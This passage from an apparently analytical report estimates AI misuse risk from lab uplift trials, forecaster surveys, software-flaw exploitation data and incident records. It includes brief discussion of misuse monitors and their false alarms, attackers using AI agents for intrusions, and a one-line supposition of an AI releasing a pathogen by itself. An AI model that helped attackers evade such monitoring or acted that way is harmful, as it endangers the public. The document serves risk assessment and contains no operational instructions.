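*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience as a barrier. Active Site's control group provides some support for this, since 55% learned to grow cells in eight weeks with only the internet for help. But only about 7% completed all three core tasks, even in a well-equipped laboratory, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle.

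### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common procedure that takes three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

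On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. If the model had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A final laboratory test found the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. Staff helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

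The pilot was more useful for its lessons about design. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, because a trial can't show much improvement if most controls succeed. Active Site's trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If 25% of controls succeed, a trial needs about 43 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, compared with about 250 if 6.6% succeed. Researchers could run a larger pilot without AI to find a task of suitable difficulty.

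They also recommend dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In Active Site's trial, researchers could have given everyone healthy cells for the virus task, whether or not they had managed to grow their own. Everyone in each group could then have attempted the task, so the comparison would not have depended on who had passed the previous one. This would measure each skill better, but would not show how many people could complete the whole process without such help.

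A more debatable recommendation is to give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people use AI. Such descriptions should accompany a controlled comparison instead of replacing it, because they can't supply the chance of success that a risk model needs. Observation did help at Los Alamos by showing why participants got stuck, which success rates alone would not have shown. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

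### Why a trial may understate the risk

Participants may not have used the models well. They had only four hours of general training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have checked a picture of their cells or equipment. But neither using the models more nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells. Simply using the models more may therefore not help much, though people who learned to ask better questions and recognise wrong answers might do better.

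The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers more worrying but less detailed evidence. In the institute's internal studies, beginners with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates or control-group results for these studies. More determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra use helped.

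The time limit may have affected the results, as in the planning trials. Participants had 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home. People with models had got further when the trial ended, so more of them might have finished in a longer trial. But part of their advantage was speed, so the controls might also have caught up.

The models in the trial are now old. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants used its predecessors for most of the eight weeks. People may also build tools that make a model easier to use in a laboratory, which would raise its uplift without any change to the model.

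The trial tested only beginners, but people with some training may get more from a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a basic university education in biology helps people ask precise questions and judge the answers. But trained people would also do better without a model, so their risk ratio could be lower than beginners' even if their gain in percentage points were larger.

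### Why a trial may overstate the risk

Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials and safety training. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment, perhaps without attracting attention. Participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one process. The DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. Even someone who completed all the tasks would have been far from causing an epidemic.

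These simplifications make the success rates higher than an attacker's would be, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the risk ratio. Suppose a laboratory trial finds success rates of 6% without a model and 9% with one, but only one attacker in ten could obtain what the trial supplied. The real rates would be 0.6% and 0.9%, so the ratio would still be 1.5, but the gain would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.3. The real ratio would be higher than the trial's if the model also helped people obtain supplies, and lower if most people with a model failed at a later step it couldn't help with.

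The trial used models without filters, so it overstates the effect of the released products unless attackers can easily get past the safeguards. It also kept both groups from asking other people for help by email or on forums. A real attacker might find a knowledgeable person to ask, which would raise the success rate without AI and could reduce how much a model adds.

Analysts can't assume that these biases cancel. They can adjust for some by separately estimating the chance of completing each missing step, such as obtaining materials. They need new trials to account for differences in models, training and time.

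### Cost, staff and timing

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of its researchers published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 500 people needed to detect a doubling would cost $6.2 million, though the cost per person should be lower because much of the preparation would be the same. The researcher argues that money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year.

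Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Companies often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Four new leading models appeared while Active Site's trial was running, and the full paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, developers had already replaced the models it covered.

The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, with cheaper benchmark tests for each new model in between. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do in a laboratory. If a trial found a serious risk, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released, provided it had prepared them in advance. Models that anyone can download would need a trial before release, because the developer can't take back the copies.

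Participants in Active Site's trial could switch between models, so its design can't show which model helped. A trial could instead assign a separate group to each model, with all the groups sharing one control group and one laboratory. Testing several models in one trial this way would save money, but each comparison would still need enough people to detect the effect.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models or with trained participants. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on Active Site's 2025 results for evidence on beginners in the laboratory. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial and suggests extending it to groups such as PhD students. The most informative next trial would randomly assign both beginners and people with some training to a 2025 model, a 2026 model or the internet alone. This could separate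 the effect of the newer model from that of the user's skill.

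## Forecasts checked against a trial result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results of Active Site's trial before they came out, so the trial tested forecasters as well as models.

### What the forecasters expected

Respondents predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Most overestimated how well beginners would do and greatly overestimated how much models would help. The table shows the median forecasts, with the gain and ratio calculated from them.

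| | Internet only | With models | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had been more optimistic than the median respondent.

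The result for people with models was more surprising than the result for controls. If the true success rate for controls were 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with models were 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would be almost impossible. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would happen less than once in 200 trials.

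METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), the essay by one of the trial's researchers, describes beginners' ability without AI as a major point of disagreement before the trial. The forecasts show this disagreement, with the virologists' median for controls almost four times the superforecasters'. The virologists may have forecast higher because they do laboratory work every day and have forgotten how hard it was to learn, but this is only a guess.

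### How firm the ranking is

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest away, but the statistical support for this ranking is weak. The institute compared the groups with t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and no p-value was below the usual 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the forecast with models and 0.18 for the forecast without. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups together gave 0.24 and 0.73. A test based on ranks would have suited these forecasts better, because a few extreme answers can stop a t-test from detecting a difference between typical members of two groups.

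The institute also used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing respondents to see how much the result depended on who happened to take part. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts came next and virologists had the highest. This order is therefore probably right, but researchers usually want more certainty.

The institute looked for the most accurate individuals by calculating *s-scores* on 12 questions with known answers. An s-score is based on a person's quantiles and is better when their forecasts are both accurate and informative. In a common rule of this type, the penalty for a 90% quantile is 0.1 times its distance from the true value if it is too high, and 0.9 times the distance if it is too low. The trial's success rate with models was 5.2%, so the penalty would be about 5.5 points for a 90% quantile of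 60%, 1.5 for one of 20%, and 2 for one of 3%.

The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. Their absence is better evidence of lower accuracy than the t-tests are, although the institute calls the choice of the top fifth arbitrary. Someone who overestimated beginners would probably have been wrong on most of the 12 questions, so the set counts as far fewer than 12 independent seed questions, too few to justify Classical Model weights.

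### Success rates or the effect of AI

The superforecasters were closer to the trial's two success rates, but the virologists were closer on the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. This ratio was 0.79 in the trial, compared with 1.3 for the virologists' median forecasts and 2 for the superforecasters'. The virologists' ratio also almost matches the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters were slightly closer on the gain from AI in percentage points.

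The score that matters depends on what an analyst needs from the panel. Suppose the analyst knows from past cases that 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI, and needs only a ratio to multiply this by. The superforecasters' medians would give a success rate with AI of 0.2%, and the virologists' would give 0.13%. If the analyst also needed the panel to estimate the success rate with AI directly, the virologists' 40% would be nearly eight times the rate found in the trial.

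But the virologists may have given a low ratio because they overrated beginners, not because they had any special insight into the models. Someone who expects 30% of controls to succeed can't give a ratio above 3.3, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, while someone who expects 8% can give one as high as 12.5.

The ratio of two medians can also differ from the median of the individual ratios. Suppose one forecaster predicts a success rate of 5% without models and 10% with them, a second predicts 10% and 30%, and a third predicts 30% in both cases. The medians are 10% and 30%, which gives a ratio of 3, but the forecasters' own ratios are 2, 3 and 1, with a median of 2. The typical virologist may therefore have expected a ratio well above or below 1.3, and finding out which would require the individual answers.

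The trial's 95% interval for the ratio includes both groups' forecasts, so the trial can't settle which group was right about it. The trial gives much stronger evidence against the success rates the virologists forecast than against anyone's forecast of the ratio.

### Revised estimates of a major outbreak

The institute also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Accidents counted as well as attacks, as in its earlier epidemic survey. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

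If the people who changed their minds had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen less than 1% of the time. But everyone who saw the other forecasts also saw the trial result, so the survey can't separate their effects. Three months of other news about AI may also have changed people's minds.

The revision is much smaller than the disagreement between respondents. In the first survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute reports two starting medians for the full group, 0.3% in its main text and 0.2% in a chart with an explanatory footnote. Estimates were much closer together in the second survey. Respondents may have been persuaded by the shared evidence, or they may just have moved towards the group.

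### Whether the revision was too small

Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk for several imaginary results of a repeat trial with 2026 models. If 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of controls did, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate was 0.7%. This is a little more than double the 0.3% they gave if only 5% succeeded with models. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. The three answers lie close to a straight line:

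outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate with models

On this line, about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no beginner with a model could do the work. This is reasonable because trained scientists, governments and accidents could also cause an outbreak. Respondents did think success in the trial was strongly related to the ability to make a more dangerous virus. After the result, they lowered their forecasts of beginners' ability to make one by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

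But the line also implies that someone who expected 27% of people with models to succeed should have started with a risk of about 0.74%, and cut it to about 0.3% on learning that only 5.2% had succeeded, a fall of nearly 60%. The actual median started at 0.3% and fell by a third. For superforecasters, who expected 16% to succeed, the line implies a smaller fall of about 40%.

There are good reasons for a smaller revision. The outbreak question was about 2028, when models will be more capable than those in the trial, and the hypothetical results also came from newer models than the trial's. As in the epidemic survey, group medians also need not be exactly consistent with one another.

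Another explanation is that people react more to imaginary results than to real ones, because asking about a result suggests that it should matter. Or they may never have connected their forecast of the trial with their forecast of an outbreak. Williams raises a similar possibility about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. The median biorisk expert there expected no biological attack by 2050 to kill more than 100,000 people, but gave a 3% chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity. The experts may have had other routes to disaster in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

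The medians suggest, but don't prove, that respondents changed their forecasts less than their own earlier answers implied they should. The institute could check by comparing what each person said they would believe after a result near 5% with what they believed after seeing one.

### The opposite error on benchmarks

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. 38 of the questions now have answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

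| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have given all four outcomes too low a probability. If the questions were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

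Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extrapolating the trend.

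Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on long-term catastrophic risks. Similarly, the forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's result most accurately gave only slightly lower outbreak risks than everyone else. So far, then, knowing who did well on questions that can be scored doesn't much help us judge whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

Later forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. Most respondents to the 2025 epidemic survey predicted that a model would match expert virologists years later than one did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents forecast the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.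 The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Tests and practical effects

A survey of 421 people interested in AI included forecasts of both AI's progress on tests and its practical effect, so it can help check whether people underrate the first and overrate the second. Most respondents were recruited through a newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results below.

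| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
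| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts on tests were roughly right: too low on two tests, too high on one and almost exact on the other two. Its members were enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were forecasting only one year ahead, while the 2022 participants had to look further ahead and did so before the release of ChatGPT.

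The practical forecasts don't fit the pattern either. People overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, which gave $4.7 billion when the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would give only $19.2 billion.

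Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating how much models help non-experts. But OpenAI rates its own models, and it can raise the rating without anyone having tested how beginners perform in a laboratory. The forecasters may have underestimated OpenAI's caution or the models' test scores and still have been right about how much the models help non-experts in practice.

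The evidence that people underrate AI's progress on tests is fairly good for forecasts made in 2022 and weaker for later ones. The evidence that they overrate its practical effects comes mainly from one trial. A tendency to overrate practical effects would not be unique to AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

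A simpler possible explanation for the superforecasters' record is that they habitually expect little change, rather than having any special insight into AI. They gave low forecasts in both cases, which were wrong when AI improved quickly on tests and closer to right when it helped little in the laboratory. However, their forecast for the controls, which had nothing to do with AI, was also close.

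If both errors are real, someone who forecasts the risk in 2028 from scratch may underestimate the models' capabilities and overestimate what people can do with them, and the two errors partly cancel. SaferAI's benchmark-based approach replaces the forecast of capabilities with a measured score but still asks experts how much a model with that score would help a real attacker. This would remove the error that lowers the risk estimate and keep the one that raises it.

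### What one trial can settle

The trial is strong evidence against many respondents' belief that at least a quarter of beginners with mid-2025 models would complete the core tasks in eight weeks. METR's essay concludes from the result that the biological risk from current AI is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but stresses that the trial directly covers only one danger, beginners doing laboratory work. A trial of whether models help teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, and the forecasts of this trial don't show how accurately anyone would predict its result.

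Respondents may have relied too heavily on the result after seeing it. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%. Both are small increases on the trial's 5.2%, given that Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that 2026 models give better advice.

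## Records of real misuse and how often people try

Active Site's trial and the forecasts of its result concern the chance that an attempt succeeds. To estimate how many people try and how often, analysts need records of what people have done. The table compares the main kinds of record.

| Record | What it counts | What it misses | Can it establish AI's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on banned accounts | Users a developer caught misusing its model | Misuse of other companies' models and of downloaded ones | Yes for the model's help, seldom for what the user did next |
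| Police and security-agency data | Crimes that victims or investigators report | Most failed attempts, and victims who keep quiet | Rarely, because victims see only the result |
| Incident databases | Events that reached the press or that someone submitted | Misuse that nobody noticed or wrote about | Usually, since AI's involvement is a condition of entry |
| Historical attack records | Known plots and attacks, mostly from before today's models | Plots that ended before anyone found out | No, but they give a baseline without AI |

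### Problems with each kind of record

A developer can read the conversation, so it can best see what the model contributed. But one person can open many accounts, so the number of accounts may not match the number of people, and a banned user may carry on with another company's model. Requests also don't show how many people attempted harm, since the real conversations that Chen and colleagues labelled record what people asked for but not what they did with the answers.

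Automatic monitoring can also produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent users will flag about 10,090 accounts, and fewer than 1% of those will belong to attackers. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but the published total depends partly on how many accounts they have time to review.

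Police figures cover many more crimes but contain little information about AI. Someone who loses money to a fake bank message usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If reported fraud rises by 10% in a year, AI may have caused all of the rise or none of it. AI may even have added more than 10%, if better checks by banks offset part of the increase.

The contents of an incident database depend heavily on its entry rules. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 134. They required a public record of the conversation and harm to the organisation running the AI system. A case in which a fraudster quietly uses a chatbot to write messages meets neither condition. The researchers attributed 15% of the cases they kept, or about 20, to intentional abuse. This share can't be converted into a rate of misuse without knowing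 how many conversations the incidents came from.

Records of terrorism contain so few cases that the definition of an attack can change the estimated rate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses past cases to estimate how often capable people would attempt an attack. It cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. An analyst could reasonably count these as chemical attacks or leave them out.

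### How many software flaws attackers use

Cybersecurity has the most data. Authorised organisations give each reported software security flaw a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Security companies and agencies keep separate lists of the flaws that attackers have exploited in real attacks. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how often people use a harmful capability once it exists.

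The American security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. It says researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the count as 100,222 and reports that VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws so far that year. VulnCheck describes the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%.

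VulnCheck's own half-yearly analysis shows that the share has been stable only within 2026. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). In that latest period, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

The 1.4% also divides the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, whatever their age, by the flaws published in the same period, so it is not quite a share. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws of any age to its list in 2025, but according to CyberScoop, only 422 of the flaws published that year were exploited by the end of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) separately tracks the flaws that Anthropic found. The table calculates the share for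 each definition, using a count of 48,150 flaws published in 2025 that Cornelißen cites.

| Comparison | Exploited | Published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published in 2025 and exploited by the end of that year | 422 | 48,150 | 0.9% |
| Flaws of any age newly listed in 2025, against those published in 2025 | 884 | 48,150 | 1.8% |
| The same for January to June 2026 | 495 | about 35,000 | 1.4% |
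| The same for January to mid-November 2026 | 1,363 | 100,222 | 1.4% |
| Flaws found with AI's help, by mid-2026 | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| Flaws found by Anthropic, by November 2026 | 2 | 442 | 0.5% |

The number of exploited flaws can rise sharply while the share of flaws exploited stays steady, and defenders' workload depends on the number. VulnCheck listed about 82 exploited flaws a month in the first half of 2026. If its November total follows the same counting rules, it listed almost 200 a month after that, more than twice as many, although the share stayed the same.

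Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows counts of published and exploited software flaws but not the ratio between them. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Counts of exploited flaws also vary by source. Zero Day Clock combines several lists and shows 674 additions in the first eight months of 2026. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's threat research, gives 141 for the same months, apparently because Google counts only flaws that were also disclosed in that period. By Google's count, the monthly rate was two-thirds higher than in 2025.

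### From capability to use

Attackers don't exploit most known flaws, even when someone has published code for doing so. VulnCheck found more than 14,000 pieces of exploit code for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. Since attackers exploited 422 of that year's flaws, they exploited at most about 4% of those with public code. Some of the code was useless, though. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a posting because it contains no exploit code.

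An evaluator should therefore not assume that doubling the number of known flaws doubles the number of attacks. Attackers need only a few flaws that work against the targets they want. The 1.4% is a share of flaws, so it is not an execution likelihood. A flaw that one gang used once counts the same as one that a hundred gangs used against thousands of companies. The figure also doesn't measure the chance that a person who learns of a flaw will use it.

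It is also an average over flaws that differ widely in their value to an attacker, so a model that found only the most useful ones could enable many attacks without changing the average much. Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent flaws. Among the flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck may still add many of the flaws published in the autumn to its list.

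Garrity concludes that the data do not suggest AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited than others. With 14 cases out of 1,061, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be half the overall rate or well above it. The sample also consists only of flaws that researchers found with AI and reported so that someone could fix them. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, so the flaw enters the lists only after someone notices an attack, and then probably without any mention of AI.

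None of these counts record whether the attacker used AI. That can't be inferred from whether a person or an AI found the flaw, or from how long ago it was found.

### The rise in attacks with AI agents

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on attackers' use of AI. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using software that was designed for testing defences and lets AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in.

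The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In risk-model terms, the main change was in the number of attempts, which a trial of success rates would not measure.

Only two months earlier, on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. An analyst who took this as evidence that attackers would not use the new capability would soon have been wrong, because base rates of attempts can go out of date as quickly as trial results.

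The NCSC partly blamed cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. Once people download a model, its developer can't see how they use it, and a reseller hides who the real customer is. The number of reported account bans could therefore stay flat while attacks rise.

"A marked rise" is hard to use in a calculation, because it could mean 30% or a factor of ten. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The NCSC says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) that its assessments draw partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders can't check. But it names Artex as the most prominent attack tool. If a known tool leaves recognisable traces, investigators can establish AI's role more firmly than they could for a fraudulent email.

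An analyst would also want to know who carried out the extra attacks. Past success rates are a reasonable guide if existing groups are attacking more often. But if cheap tools have attracted newcomers, the average chance of success may be lower, in which case the old rate would overstate the harm.

### The rule of three

For some harms, such as an AI-enabled attack that kills thousands of people, there is no recorded case to count. The absence still limits how common the harm can be. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of producing the event. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the analyst sets this chance to 5%:

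(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 1%.

For attacks that could happen at any time, the analyst can use a yearly rate *r* instead. The chance of no attacks in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), and setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*T*. Three years without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack therefore rule out only rates above about one a year.

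The true rate could be far below this upper bound. Ruling out even the epidemic survey's higher figure of 1.5% a year would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

The bound also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's o3 model matched expert virologists on a test in April 2025. If only the time since then is relevant, the record is about 20 months long as of December 2026, and the bound rises to 1.8 attacks a year.

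### Choosing a wider reference class

Dividing the same three years into smaller pieces does not lower the bound. With 200 countries, there are 600 country-years without an attack, so the rule gives at most 0.5% per country per year. Multiplied by 200 countries, that is again a worldwide bound of one attack a year. Counting users instead of countries gives the same result. Only additional evidence can lower the bound, and it has to come from a wider reference class (a larger set of cases that the analyst treats as comparable).

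The analyst could include the years before AI. If the record contained no attack of this kind in 60 years, with or without AI, the bound would fall to 3/60, or 5% a year. But this assumes that AI has not changed the rate, and the analyst is trying to find out whether it has.

The effect of this assumption can be calculated. Suppose capable AI existed for only the last three of the 60 years and multiplied the earlier rate by *k*. The 57 earlier years then count for less, and the bound on today's rate becomes:

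3*k* / (57 + 3*k*)

| Assumed effect of AI on the rate | Upper bound on today's yearly rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Doubled | 0.10 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 0.21 |
| Multiplied by 20 | 0.51 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 0.84 |

If AI has had a large effect, data from earlier years is of little use, and the bound moves back towards one a year. Reporting the 5% without stating the assumption would be circular, because the 5% depends on AI being harmless.

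Analysts can also include less deadly attacks. In the records that Gupta and colleagues cite, about 5% of chemical releases caused at least 100 casualties (95% interval roughly 3% to 9%). If investigators found that AI had helped with two chemical releases a year, an analyst could multiply by 5% and estimate one mass-casualty attack every ten years. This estimate is far more informative than a bound of one a year, but it assumes that AI-assisted releases would be no deadlier than earlier ones. That may be wrong if AI mainly helps attackers who would otherwise have made serious mistakes.

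Analysts can report several reference classes side by side and state the assumption behind each. If they want to use only one, they should choose it before seeing the results, just as they should with the formula for averaging a panel's estimates.

### Deterrence, hidden attempts and safeguards

Past rates also depend on why people held back. Some would-be attackers fear punishment, and others expect to fail. A model that raises the chance of success does little to reduce the first group's fear but gives the second group less reason to hold back, so attempts may rise along with the success rate. Multiplying the old number of attempts by the new success rate would then underestimate the risk. The NCSC's report suggests that cybercriminals respond to lower costs. People who might want to cause mass deaths are a different group, and the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)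 that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want.

Many attempts leave no record, since someone who tries to make a weapon at home and gives up may never be noticed. A record with no successful attacks therefore limits only the estimated number of successes, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. One hundred attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each and one attempt a year with a 10% chance fit such a record equally well. The two cases call for different precautions because they differ in what a more helpful model would have to do. If it made success ten times as likely, both would average one success a year, but in the second case the lone attacker would have to succeed every time.

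If observers notice only a fraction *d* of attempts, the bound on attempts becomes 3/(*dT*). If they notice one in ten, three years without a known attempt are compatible with up to ten attempts a year. Investigators would notice almost any mass-casualty attack, but they might not learn that the attackers had used AI. If they learned of the AI use only half the time, the bound on AI-enabled attacks would double to two a year.

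Even in cybersecurity, each observer sees only part of what happens. VulnCheck runs decoy computers that attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on the list kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Seventy-nine sources were the first to report at least one exploited flaw, and the source with the most first reports had only 70.

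Refusing dangerous requests and banning the people who make them reduces the number of attempted attacks, so the record analysts want to use looks reassuring partly because these safeguards work. If safeguards stop 90% of the people who would otherwise attack, an upper bound of one attack a year with them corresponds to ten a year without them. A developer that removed its safeguards because no attacks had happened would be relying on a record that no longer applied.

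The same problem arises when a developer wants to release a model for anyone to download. Its records come from people who knew the company could read their conversations and close their accounts. Users of a downloaded model face neither risk, so more of them may attempt misuse. To estimate how many more, the developer would need data on the misuse of similar models that people can already download, which it can't collect through its own monitoring.

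## Combining the evidence into one estimate

No single source provides estimates of all four risk factors, and each estimate has a range. Multiplying the best guesses gives one number but doesn't show how wrong it could be. Multiplying all the lowest values, and then all the highest, gives a range that is too wide, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. Many analysts therefore use *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from each factor's range.

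### Simulating an attack

For their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues first fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as ransoms they use a related curve with a lowest and a highest value. A computer then does the following:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
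3. It multiplies the values to get a yearly loss.
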